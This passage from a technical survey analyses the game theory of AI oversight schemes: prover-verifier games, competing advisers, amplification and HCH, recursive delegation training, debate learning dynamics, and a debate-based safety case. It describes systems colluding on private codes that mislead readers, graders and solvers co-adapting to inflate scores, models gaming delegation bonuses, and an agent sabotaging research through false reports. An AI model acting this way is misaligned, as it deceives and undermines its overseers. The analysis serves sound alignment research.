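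Provers trained to write easy-to-check solutions were less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only on correctness. They try to avoid this loss by splitting the prover's job. A solver first learns to find correct answers and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the judge can check, keeping the same answer, while a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers.

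| | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| **Untrained model** | 9.6% |
| **Solver alone** | 57.0% |
| **Solver and translator** | 56.9% |
| **Ordinary prover-verifier game** | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. It is less clear whether the translator made the solutions easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They also concede that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

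Their theorem is again that judge-first equilibria are exactly the good outcomes, here faithful translations and a judge who is never fooled. But the proof assumes that the judge could classify every solution perfectly. It shows that the incentives wouldn't lead such a judge to misclassify solutions, and leaves open whether a weak judge can become that good.

### Advisers who compete for a user

When a single prover commits first, the result is silence. Several advisers with different interests can produce the opposite result, even though they all commit before the user does. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, every Nash equilibrium among the advisers gives the user nearly as much utility as a perfectly aligned adviser would.

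Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, each of which is right for half of all patients. The doctor can't tell which one a patient needs, but the two manufacturers' AI systems can. The doctor gets 1 if the patient receives the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each manufacturer gets the same, plus 2 if the doctor prescribes its drug and minus 2 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. The manufacturers commit to their systems, and the doctor then picks the system that is better for patients on average.

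If only one system existed, its manufacturer would do best to reveal nothing, as long as the doctor then prescribed its drug by default. Patients would get the right drug half the time. With two systems, the manufacturers' bonuses cancel out, so their payoffs add up to twice the doctor's. If a system reveals the right drug for every patient, each manufacturer gets 1 on average. If the doctor gets less than 1, the manufacturers' payoffs add up to less than 2, so at least one manufacturer gets less than 1. That manufacturer would gain by revealing everything, because the doctor would switch to its system. The doctor therefore gets 1 in every equilibrium.

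The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. No single adviser has to be close to the user. Let u* be the user's payoff with a perfectly aligned adviser and u the payoff in equilibrium. If u is below u*, any adviser could attract the user by behaving as the aligned adviser would. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by this. Taking the weighted average over all advisers gives

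u* − ε ≤ u + ε, and so u ≥ u* − 2ε

The same steps work for an approximate equilibrium. If each adviser could gain at most α by switching, the bound becomes u ≥ u* − 2ε − α. With a tolerance of 0.01, the user loses at most another 0.01, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate could require a far smaller tolerance.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary debate, because it assumes advisers who care about what the user does, and debaters care only about winning. Since debate is zero-sum, a weighted average of the debaters' payoffs can match the user's utility only if one debater's payoff already matches it.

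Whether real AI systems meet the condition is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues used 100 variants of a prompt to make a language model rate films, and compared the ratings with people's. The best weighted combination had an error about 71% lower than the best single variant, but a simple average did worse than the best single variant. They also prove that the condition probably holds for many models whose errors are independent and average out to zero. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.05. Models from companies that use similar data and methods are unlikely to have independent errors.

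In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user's payoff in the worst equilibrium was never below the bound and sometimes equalled it. When the advisers instead took turns improving their offers, about a quarter of the markets based on film ratings reached an equilibrium better for the user than the worst one. The theorem limits how much the choice of equilibrium can hurt the user, but the user's payoff still depends on which equilibrium the advisers reach.

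Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the user in this model must use each system optimally and draw correct conclusions from its output. A little randomness in the user's choices does limited harm. If the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), the user loses at most log(number of actions)/λ in expected payoff, or about 0.07 with four actions and λ = 20. False beliefs are more serious, because a user who can be persuaded of them may choose the most persuasive adviser over the most useful one.

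The guarantee can also fail when advisers serve several users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two advisers and two users, shown here with concrete numbers. One of 100 actions is right, and only the advisers know which. A user gets 1 for the right action, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for doing nothing. Adviser 1 gets ¼ if user 1 takes the right action and ¾ if user 2 does nothing. Adviser 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped.

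If each adviser must offer the same system to everyone, silence is an equilibrium. Both users do nothing and each adviser gets ¾, whereas an adviser that revealed the answer would inform both users and get only ¼. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since neither adviser can stop the other from informing the users. But the advisers prefer silence, which gives the users 0.05, the same as they would get alone.

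If the advisers can tailor their systems to each user, staying silent is no longer an equilibrium. Whatever adviser 2 does, adviser 1 gains ¼ by informing user 1, and adviser 2 likewise gains ¼ by informing user 2. Both users then learn the answer and get 1, while each adviser gets ¼ instead of ¾. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that with tailored systems, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned adviser who knows only what the relevant advisers all know. The proof requires that each adviser's utility is a sum of parts, one per user, and that for each user, some weighted combination of the advisers' parts for that user comes close to the user's own utility.

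## Amplification as one agent or as many

If the earlier systems in amplification count as players, what the scheme rewards depends on what each of them earns reward for.

### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person H and the system in training X. H and several copies of X working together form a composite, Amplify(X), which should answer questions better than X does alone. Training runs four processes at the same time:

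1. H answers sampled questions with X's help. H asks a sub-question, X answers it, and after a fixed number of sub-questions H gives a final answer.
2. A second network, H′, learns to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give these answers directly, without sub-questions.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only the answers that H can give unaided. H can then use what X has learned to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn.

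Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one task, X had to determine where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a fixed shuffle. For 32 applications, the program queried X twice, first for where 16 would take the item and then for where 16 more would take it from there. The program could look up the result of a single application without querying X. The researchers increased the problem size from 8 to 64 as X improved.

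X learned all five tasks. It needed somewhat more training steps than a network trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But it made only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues noted that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions in this way.

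### The diagram with one agent

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 diagram of amplification has one agent, the newest system. It receives the original question and gives an answer A, and its reward depends on how well A matches Â, the guess that the user assembles with the earlier systems' help.

Everitt and colleagues considered treating the earlier systems as agents too. They found that this made the diagram "complicated without adding much insight", because running a system that has already been trained is an implementation detail.

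This is a good reason if the earlier systems are finished before the new one starts training. Then no directed path runs from A to Â, so the new system can't influence its own target, as a forecaster can when a published forecast helps bring about the outcome. But in the 2018 loop, X learns from answers it helped produce a little earlier. The one-agent diagram also doesn't show what the earlier systems were trained to do. Each might have learned to match its own target, or they might all share a reward for the final answer, or there might be only one system, which answers its own sub-questions.

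### Each system matches its own target

Suppose X₁ learns to imitate a person working alone, X₂ learns to imitate a person helped by X₁, and so on. The payoff of system Xₖ is

uₖ(π) = −(average mismatch between Xₖ's answers and those of a person helped by Xₖ₋₁)

This depends only on the policies of Xₖ and Xₖ₋₁. In the mechanised diagram, an arrow runs from each system's decision rule to the next system's, and none runs back. We can therefore solve the game in order from X₁, and the solution is unique except for ties.

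The solution concepts give the same result here. X₁ has a dominant policy because no other system affects its reward. Once we know that policy, we can find the best policy for X₂, then for X₃. The order of commitment doesn't matter, because X₁ would have no reason to respond to X₂ even if X₂ committed first. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage over human organisations, which have to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences".

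Ties can still matter. If the reward counts exact matches and the person would give either of two answers equally often, both are optimal for X₁, and X₂'s target depends on which one X₁ learns. A logarithmic score removes this tie, because X₁ then does best by reproducing the person's exact probabilities.

A more serious kind of tie arises on questions that never come up in X₁'s training. X₁ loses nothing by planning a nonsensical answer to them, just as taxi 2 lost nothing by planning a foolish reply to a choice that taxi 1 never made. But the person may ask X₁ those questions while producing answers for X₂. Subgame perfection would rule out nonsensical answers by requiring the best answer to every possible question, but training can't enforce this without examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the training questions must include all the sub-questions that will arise.

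A unique equilibrium also doesn't prevent errors from accumulating. Suppose that in the shuffle task a separate system learns each level of difficulty and copies its target correctly 99% of the time. An answer about 32 applications depends on two answers about 16, each of which depends on two about 8, and so on down to 2. That makes 31 answers in all, so the final one is correct with probability

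0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73

if the errors are independent and never cancel out. Each system is within one percentage point of its best possible payoff, but 27% of the hardest answers are wrong.

### All systems share one reward

If every system earns 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, amplification becomes a coordination game. This scheme may seem attractive because it rewards useful sub-answers.

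For example, X₁ inspects a bridge and reports "yes, it is safe" or "no, it isn't". X₂ sees only the report and gives the final answer. Half of all bridges are safe. The table shows the expected payoff, which is the same for both systems. The Nash equilibria among these policies are in bold.

| | X₂ believes the report | X₂ assumes the opposite | X₂ always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ reports the truth** | **1** | 0 | ½ |
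| **X₁ reports the opposite** | 0 | **1** | ½ |
| **X₁ always reports "yes"** | ½ | ½ | **½** |

In the middle cell, the two systems use a private code in which "yes" means "no". The final answers are all correct, but anyone who reads the reports will be misled. In the bottom right cell, the report is uninformative and X₂ ignores it, and neither system can do better by changing only its own policy.

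Trembles need not remove the uninformative equilibrium, as in the case of the prover whom the judge ignores. Commitment does remove it, because a system that commits first will choose a policy that allows a payoff of 1, but that policy can equally be the truth or the private code. Payoff dominance also leaves both, and risk dominance can't separate them because they are symmetric.

Replacing X₂ with a person would break this symmetry. A person who reads "yes" as "yes" is in effect a fixed policy, so X₁'s only best response is to report the truth. In the 2018 loop, H′ combines the answers, but it is trained to imitate H and is not rewarded for correct final answers, so its training does not encourage it to adopt a code. Training H′ on the shared reward would remove this protection.

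Even when a person combines the answers, a shared reward can favour false sub-answers. Suppose the person cancels a project only when its estimated risk is above 10%, although anything above 5% is too dangerous. A system that estimates the risk at 7% would do best to report 11%, because the person would then correctly cancel the project. If the system were rewarded only for the accuracy of its own estimate, it would report 7%.

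Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when they seem honest, but warned that the debaters could then collude on "statements that sound consistent but are both lies". The bridge systems, by contrast, are rewarded based on the truth. If they were rewarded for a person's approval instead, both systems would benefit from any report that made a false final answer more convincing.

### A system that answers its own sub-questions

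If X answers the sub-questions that produce its own training answers, training can settle only when

X = Amplify(X)

A policy that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. At each step, X still earns reward only for matching a target, but the target now depends on X.

Suppose a person has to decide whether Ann is trustworthy and whether Ben is. The only evidence is that each vouches for the other, so the person trusts Ann if X says that Ben is trustworthy, and trusts Ben if X says that Ann is. Let p be the probability that X says "yes" about Ann, and r the probability that it says "yes" about Ben. At a fixed point,

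p = r and r = p

"Both yes" and "both no" satisfy this, as does any other shared probability. If we treat X's answers to the two questions as the choices of two players, each rewarded for matching its target, "both yes" and "both no" are strict equilibria. The usual refinements therefore keep both, and neither equilibrium depends on whether Ann and Ben are trustworthy.

Training may not reach a fixed point. If X starts with "yes" for Ann and "no" for Ben and updates both answers at once, the answers swap every round. Christiano and colleagues produced their training answers with an average of recent versions of X and found that this improved stability. In this example, averaging would move both probabilities of "yes" towards one half.

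Some circular questions have only one fixed point. Suppose Ann says that Ben is honest and Ben says that Ann is a liar. If p and r are the probabilities that Ann and Ben are honest, then p = r and r = 1 − p, so both must be one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses probabilities in the same way for programs that predict one another. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. A program that asks the oracle for its own output and then returns the opposite would contradict any definite prediction, but the oracle can avoid the contradiction by answering at random with equal probabilities.

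Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle always exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) sets out a proof based on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to show that equilibria exist. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that players who use the oracle to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium, and that some oracle leads them to each Nash equilibrium of the game. Choosing between consistent oracles therefore means choosing an equilibrium.

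### When only one fixed point is left

There is only one fixed point if every chain of sub-questions ends in questions that the person can answer directly. The argument goes level by level:

1. The person answers the simplest questions without consulting X, so X's policy can't affect those answers.
2. Questions one level up depend only on those answers, so their answers are determined too.
3. The same holds at every higher level.

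If X copies its targets perfectly, its answers to questions at level n are final after at most n + 1 rounds of training, whatever its initial answers were. Amplification then gives the same result as a series of separate systems that each match their own target.

Circular questions can also have a single fixed point if the person sometimes checks the facts directly. Suppose that Ann and Ben are both trustworthy, and that for each question the person investigates with probability c and otherwise relies on X. Then

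p = c + (1 − c)r and r = c + (1 − c)p

and the only solution is p = r = 1. But when c is small, small errors in training have large effects. If X says "yes" with a probability ε below its target on both questions, it settles at 1 − ε/c. If the person checks 5% of the time and X is off by one percentage point, X says "yes" only 80% of the time.

One task in the 2018 experiments contained a loop of this kind. X had to name the first step on the shortest route from one point in a network to another. The program queried X with that same question to get one candidate. For a second, it queried X again half the time and looked up a random neighbour of the starting point the other half. It returned whichever candidate was closer to the destination.

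Suppose the starting point has two neighbours, one of them on the shorter route, and X can compare the distances correctly. Let b be the probability that X names the worse neighbour. The program returns that neighbour only if both candidates are wrong, which has probability

b′ = b(b/2 + ¼)

If X always names the worse neighbour at first, b falls from 100% to 75%, then to 47%, 23% and 8%. The only fixed point is b = 0. If the second candidate always came from X, the formula would be b′ = b², which has fixed points at 0 and 1, and X could keep naming the longer route forever. The random neighbour removes the fixed point at 1 because it adds information that doesn't come from X.

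### A person consulting copies of themselves

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Paul Christiano first posted in 2016, describes an idealised limit of amplification. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the definition.

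HCH is a fixed point, so it assumes a system that answers its own sub-questions. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that there may be many fixed points, including strange ones, such as one where HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes any reader into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined unless the chains of questions end, and wrote that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

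One way to end every chain is to attach a counter to each question. The counter falls by one with every sub-question, and when it reaches zero, Hugh has to answer unaided. HCH then has one solution, but that solution may not be correct. For Ann and Ben, the answer would be whatever Hugh guesses at the end of the chain.

Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested passing along the list of questions already asked, so that Hugh could notice a circle and report that he had made no progress. The program in the 2018 experiments similarly returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. This adds another fixed point for Ann and Ben, with a question mark for both, which is unhelpful but not misleading.

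Limiting the depth rules out a universal answer only if no copy of Hugh produces one independently. If the tree has ten levels, and each copy works for a day and asks ten sub-questions, it contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", though cousin_it doubted this because a day is too short to become fluent in calculus. If one copy in a million produced a universal answer by mistake, about 1,100 would, and the answer would almost certainly reach the top.

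Real systems can only approximate HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. *Humans Consulting HCH* also describes a version in which the system gives whatever answer a person would rate most highly after consulting the same system. This gives every copy of the system an incentive to persuade the person reading its answer, which imitation doesn't do.

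### How amplification corresponds to debate

Irving and colleagues compared debate with amplification by splitting amplification into three parts. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner produces sub-questions, and a Checker combines the sub-answers into a final answer. The Answerer corresponds to one of the debaters and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner would be the other debater, except that it learns to imitate the sub-questions people ask instead of trying to defeat the Answerer.

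In theory, debate and amplification can also solve the same class of problems, PSPACE. Amplification corresponds to a recursive procedure of polynomial depth, which can solve the problems in this class.

But amplification and debate create different incentives. In amplification, a copy of X that answers a sub-question learns only from the target for that sub-question, whereas a debater answers sub-questions to defend an answer to the main question and is rewarded only according to the final verdict. A false sub-answer can therefore increase a debater's reward by helping it win, but it has no such benefit in amplification if each answer has its own target.

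Amplification also depends on people asking good sub-questions. Suppose a person wants to know which of 64 holiday destinations is best and can compare two at a time. Amplification can repeatedly halve the list, which takes six levels. In debate, one debater names a destination and the other wins by naming a better one, so two statements are enough.

Irving and colleagues suggest closing this gap by training the Questioner adversarially, to help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner could then ask about the best rival destination. Questions would no longer be limited to those humans can think of, but the Questioner's interests would conflict with the Answerer's. If the Questioner gains exactly what the Answerer loses, the scheme is a zero-sum game with a fixed judge, as in the 2019 diagram of debate, and its equilibria all have the same payoffs. Whether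 these equilibria are honest depends on whether the Checker is harder to fool with a lie than with a misleading question.

An adversarial Questioner also can't expose answers that are wrong but consistent. Suppose Ann and Ben are both trustworthy, but X says "no" about each of them. Asking what one answer implies for the other won't reveal a contradiction, so the Questioner needs at least one question that the Checker can settle without X.

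### Recursive training in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods train language models to split tasks and delegate the parts to other models or to copies of themselves. Most use automatic checks or AI judges in place of the human in the original proposal.

Some systems fit the diagram with one agent. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model learned to delegate by imitating filtered examples from a much larger one. The larger model didn't change during training, so the small model had a fixed target. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning to direct a team of sub-agents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports that Moonshot trained only the directing model and kept the sub-agents at an older version. Only the directing model could adapt, so it and the sub-agents couldn't develop a code together.

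Gandhi and colleagues train one model at every level of delegation, so the model answers its own sub-questions. They compared two rewards in a crafting game where a program can check every sub-task. The model succeeded on 89% of test problems when each copy earned reward for its own sub-task, and on 79% when every copy received the reward for the main task. The shared reward makes the copies players in a coordination game, but the lower score doesn't show that they reached a bad equilibrium. A shared reward also gives each copy less information about its own mistakes, which slows learning. When sub-tasks can't be checked, Gandhi and colleagues suggest using success on the main task as a substitute, which is again a shared reward.

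They also tested a bonus for delegating well. When the bonus depended on the number of successful sub-tasks, the model created many easy, unnecessary ones, and its success on the main task eventually collapsed. Basing the bonus on the share of successful sub-tasks avoided this. So even when sub-answers have their own targets, the choice of sub-questions can create further incentives.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the same model splits tasks, solves the parts and grades the results. Before delegating a sub-task, the model writes the criteria for success. Lyu and colleagues warn that if the reward for the main task also trained the criteria, the grading and the solving could adapt to each other so that scores rise without better work. Giving everything a passing grade could then be a stable outcome, much like "both yes" for Ann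 and Ben.

To prevent this, they run the same sub-task several times, have an outside judge assess each attempt, and reward criteria that rank the successes above the failures. On a benchmark where sub-tasks have no automatic check, this raised average success from 51% to 60%. The full method, which also rewards useful delegation, reached 65%, compared with 52% for the method of Gandhi and colleagues. It needed about a quarter as many calls to the judge.

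In another test, on the crafting game, Lyu and colleagues added a reward for criteria that gave the attempts widely different scores, and success fell from 75% to 66%. They point out that reversing the ranking doesn't change the spread of the scores. The added reward therefore has the same weakness as the shared reward for the bridge systems, which is equally high for the truth and for its mirror image.

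*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a simpler loop, in which a model revises its answers and then learns to give the revised answers at the first attempt. If T describes how one revision changes the probabilities of the possible answers, n rounds of this training have the same effect as n revisions:

μₙ = μ₀Tⁿ

where μ₀ is the distribution of the model's original answers and μₙ the distribution after n rounds. Under the paper's assumptions, repeated rounds approach a single limit.

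That limit need not be the truth. Suppose a revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a correct one with probability b. If accuracy is a before a revision, it is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f afterwards, and the fixed point is f/(f + b). With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, accuracy approaches 75% whether the model starts at 20% or 90%.

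## What trained debaters converge to

The results on debate so far describe debaters who are already in an equilibrium or close to one. Training starts from an ordinary language model and changes it in small steps, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and becomes more likely to give those that earn more reward. When two debaters learn this way, each one's progress changes the other's best strategy, so they may never reach an equilibrium.

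### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 gets 1 if the sides match and −1 if they don't, and player 2 gets the opposite. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Let x be player 1's probability of showing heads minus the probability of showing tails, and let y be the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is then xy. Suppose both players learn by gradient steps, so that each moves in the direction that raises its own payoff:

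x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx

where η is the step size. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, and the squared distance from it grows with every step:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The table shows one round of the resulting spiral with η = 0.1.

| Step | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 75% | 50% |
| **16** | 49% | 23% |
| **32** | 21% | 51% |
| **47** | 49% | 82% |
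| **63** | 84% | 50% |

Player 2 moves away from whichever side player 1 shows most, and player 1 follows. After about 140 steps, one of them shows the same side every time. But averaged over the first 63 steps, player 1 shows heads 50.0% of the time and player 2 shows heads 51.5% of the time, which is close to the equilibrium.

If the players take turns updating their strategies instead of updating them together, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) recounts an earlier proof that players using a broad family of learning rules, including gradient descent, move away from the Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, although their average play converges to it.

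Training doesn't cycle in a debate between the truth and a single lie. The truth's advantage is h − ½ whatever the opponent does, where h is again the probability that the truth beats the lie, so the gradient always points the same way. But training can cycle in the rock-paper-scissors debate between the truth and two lies. The correct answer wins a third of these debates in equilibrium, but a network still cycling may give the correct answer almost always or almost never, depending on when training stops.

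### How the original model affects the result

Developers often penalise a language model for drifting away from the original model during training. A penalty of this kind can stop the cycling. In matching pennies, suppose each step also pulls both players slightly towards an even mix:

x′ = x + η(y − τx) and y′ = y − η(x + τy)

The squared distance from equilibrium now changes by a factor of (1 − ητ)² + η². When η and τ are both 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, so the players spiral inwards.

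In debate, the pull is towards the original model's answers, which need not be an even mix. Suppose the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the debate between the truth and one lie, the best policy then satisfies

odds of telling the truth = original odds × e^((h − ½)/β)

The table shows how often the trained debater tells the truth when β is 0.05.

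| | Original model truthful 10% of the time | Original model truthful 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **h = 0.5** | 10% | 50% |
| **h = 0.52** | 14% | 60% |
| **h = 0.6** | 45% | 88% |
| **h = 0.8** | 98% | 99.8% |

At h = 0.5, every combination of policies is an equilibrium if there is no penalty. Adding the penalty leaves only one equilibrium, in which both debaters are exactly as truthful as the original model. The penalty therefore selects an equilibrium for reasons unrelated to the truth. When the truth has only a slight advantage, the original model still largely determines the result.

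Some evidence suggests that ordinary training methods cope well with zero-sum games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary methods with methods designed to find equilibria, in more than 7,000 training runs on five large games. The specialised methods did no better on exploitability, which is how much a player loses to the best possible opponent. Researchers could calculate exploitability exactly in these games, but nobody can do so for debates in natural language.

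### No-regret debate

Another approach accepts that play may keep changing and makes a guarantee about the average. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single policy throughout. Let r₁ and r₂ be the players' average regrets per round, v player 1's average payoff, and π̄₁ and π̄₂ the players' average policies. In a zero-sum game, by definition,

highest u(π₁, π̄₂) over all π₁ = v + r₁

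lowest u(π̄₁, π₂) over all π₂ = v − r₂

The payoff u(π̄₁, π̄₂) can't be below v − r₂, so player 1 can gain at most r₁ + r₂ by switching from its average policy. The same holds for player 2. If both regrets approach zero, the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, even if their policies keep cycling.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to debate. The main obstacle is that the number N of possible statements is too large for standard algorithms to go through one by one. The paper assumes that each debater can consult an oracle that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far.

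An oracle that gives exact best responses isn't enough, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret with it in every game. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent could predict a player who always best-responds to the past. Adding random noise to the payoffs before each search makes the player harder to predict. An existing algorithm that does this has an average regret on the order of

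√(ln N / T)

after T rounds. If a statement consists of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln N is about 1,080. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 11 million rounds to bring average regret down to 0.01. To come within the 0.00004 of equilibrium that prover-estimator debate could require, it would take about 2.7 trillion.

The approach rests on several assumptions that real training may not meet:

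- **The oracle.** Finding the best argument against all earlier versions of an opponent is most of what training is supposed to achieve. Reinforcement learning often trains each debater only against the current version of the other.
- **A fixed game.** The guarantee covers one game with the same payoffs in every round, whereas training presents new questions all the time.
- **Use of the average.** To play the average policy, developers would have to keep the earlier versions of the network and pick one at random for each debate. The guarantee doesn't cover the final version on its own.
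- **An honest equilibrium.** Low regret brings debaters close to an equilibrium but has no effect on whether the answers there are true.

The guarantee is also weaker outside zero-sum games. Chen and colleagues' new algorithm leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action based on a shared signal and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. In one such equilibrium of the debate that rewarded agreement, both debaters are honest or both lie, depending on a coin toss, so half of the answers are false.

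Chen and colleagues added noise to debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Only the debaters saw the text. Noise in the judge's scores, combined with more random wording, raised the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). They prompted the debaters without training them, so the experiment doesn't test whether regret falls or play converges.

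*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* analyses debaters who don't know the judge's rule at the start. Each round, they see a new question and afterwards learn only the verdict, not the correct answer. For some problems, opposing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. So even if debate rewards trained debaters for honesty, competition may not be the best way to train them.

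### One network in both roles

In self-play, one network usually plays both debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a single model that acts as either Alice, who solves a problem, or Bob, who criticises her solution, depending on the prompt. Any update to one debater's policy can therefore change the other's.

If the network had no input identifying its role, these updates could cancel out. Suppose one network plays both sides of matching pennies with the same x. A gradient step raises x by ηx in player 1's role and lowers it by ηx in player 2's role. The network therefore stays wherever it starts, although only x = 0 is an equilibrium. Role prompts avoid this by letting the network learn different behaviour for each role. Even so, Kenton and colleagues note that Alice's and Bob's learning may interfere, and that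 separate networks would take twice the memory.

Two debaters with the same job don't have this problem, because their updates push the shared policy in the same direction. But in a symmetric debate, a network that plays against itself wins half the time whether or not it is improving, so its win rate doesn't measure progress.

A debater's memory matters too. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) distinguish forgetful agents, which don't remember what they observed or chose earlier, from absent-minded agents, which don't even know whether they have already made a decision. In a mechanised diagram, an absent-minded agent has one decision-rule node with arrows to several decisions.

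Their example of forgetfulness is a version of matching pennies. One player chooses a side in advance and confirms it on the day, without remembering the earlier choice. If the two choices differ, this player loses. Suppose that the forgetful player otherwise wins when the coins differ, and randomises separately at each choice. Then no Nash equilibrium exists:

1. If the opponent shows heads more than half the time, the forgetful player should choose tails both times. But the opponent should then always show tails. The same argument applies with heads and tails swapped.
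2. If the opponent shows heads exactly half the time, the forgetful player only has to avoid a contradiction, so it should always choose the same side. But the opponent should then always match that side.

The order of commitment now matters even though the game is zero-sum. If the opponent commits first, it shows each side half the time, and the forgetful player wins 50% of games by always choosing heads. If the forgetful player commits first, its best strategy is to toss a coin for each choice. It then contradicts itself half the time and wins half of the remaining games, or 25% overall. The earlier result that commitment makes no difference in zero-sum games depended on players remembering their own moves.

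The same thing could happen to a debater that must defend one of two answers in its opening and closing statements but can't see the opening when it writes the closing. Most protocols prevent this by showing each debater the transcript. A debater could still forget if the transcript became too long for the network to read, or if it planned its strategy in private reasoning that it couldn't see later.

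Fox and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists if players can choose a complete plan at random before the game starts. The forgetful player would toss one coin and choose the same side both times. Developers could get the same effect with networks by randomly picking one of several trained versions at the start of each debate.

This solution can be costly for an absent-minded agent. Fox and colleagues use the example of a driver who passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether one has already gone by. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving on past both 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, one who never exits gets 1, and tossing a coin between these plans before the trip can't do better than 1. A driver who exits with probability e at each junction expects

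4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = (1 − e)(1 + 3e)

which is highest at e = ⅓, where it equals 4/3. A network in a recursive debate could be in a similar position if it saw only a sub-claim and couldn't tell how far the debate had progressed.

Imperfect recall also makes equilibria harder to find. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), solving two-player zero-sum games is NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall, so probably no efficient method solves all such games.

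### What a safety case needs from training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
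2. In every such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share doesn't grow much once the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems about debate protocols support only the second claim. To support the first, a developer has to show that networks of realistic size can play an approximate equilibrium and that training has converged to the right policies. Good play in particular debates isn't enough to show this, because the equilibrium concerns policies for all debates.

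A developer can see that training has settled when further training brings little extra reward. But this shows only a local equilibrium, where no small change to a network helps. A large change might still help. The second claim assumes it wouldn't, but Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for this. Their evidence is that efficient algorithms can find equilibria of small Stackelberg games whose moves fit in a table, but debates in natural language are far larger.

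For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to continue debate training while the agent is in use. The agent's answers and actions would still go through debates, and developers would update the network after every k steps. If one decision can do at most ρ damage, a network that has gone wrong can do about ρk before the next update. This is acceptable only when ρk is small, so Buhl and colleagues also propose keeping the agent in an offline data centre, resetting it after each task, and debating its final research paper several times before anyone uses it.

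They don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind today. One of the largest gaps is exploration.

### When a model avoids exploring

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Suppose a network stores its probability p of telling the truth as a number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training adjusts θ. In the debate between the truth and one lie, a debater's win rate rises with θ at the rate

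(h − ½) × p(1 − p)

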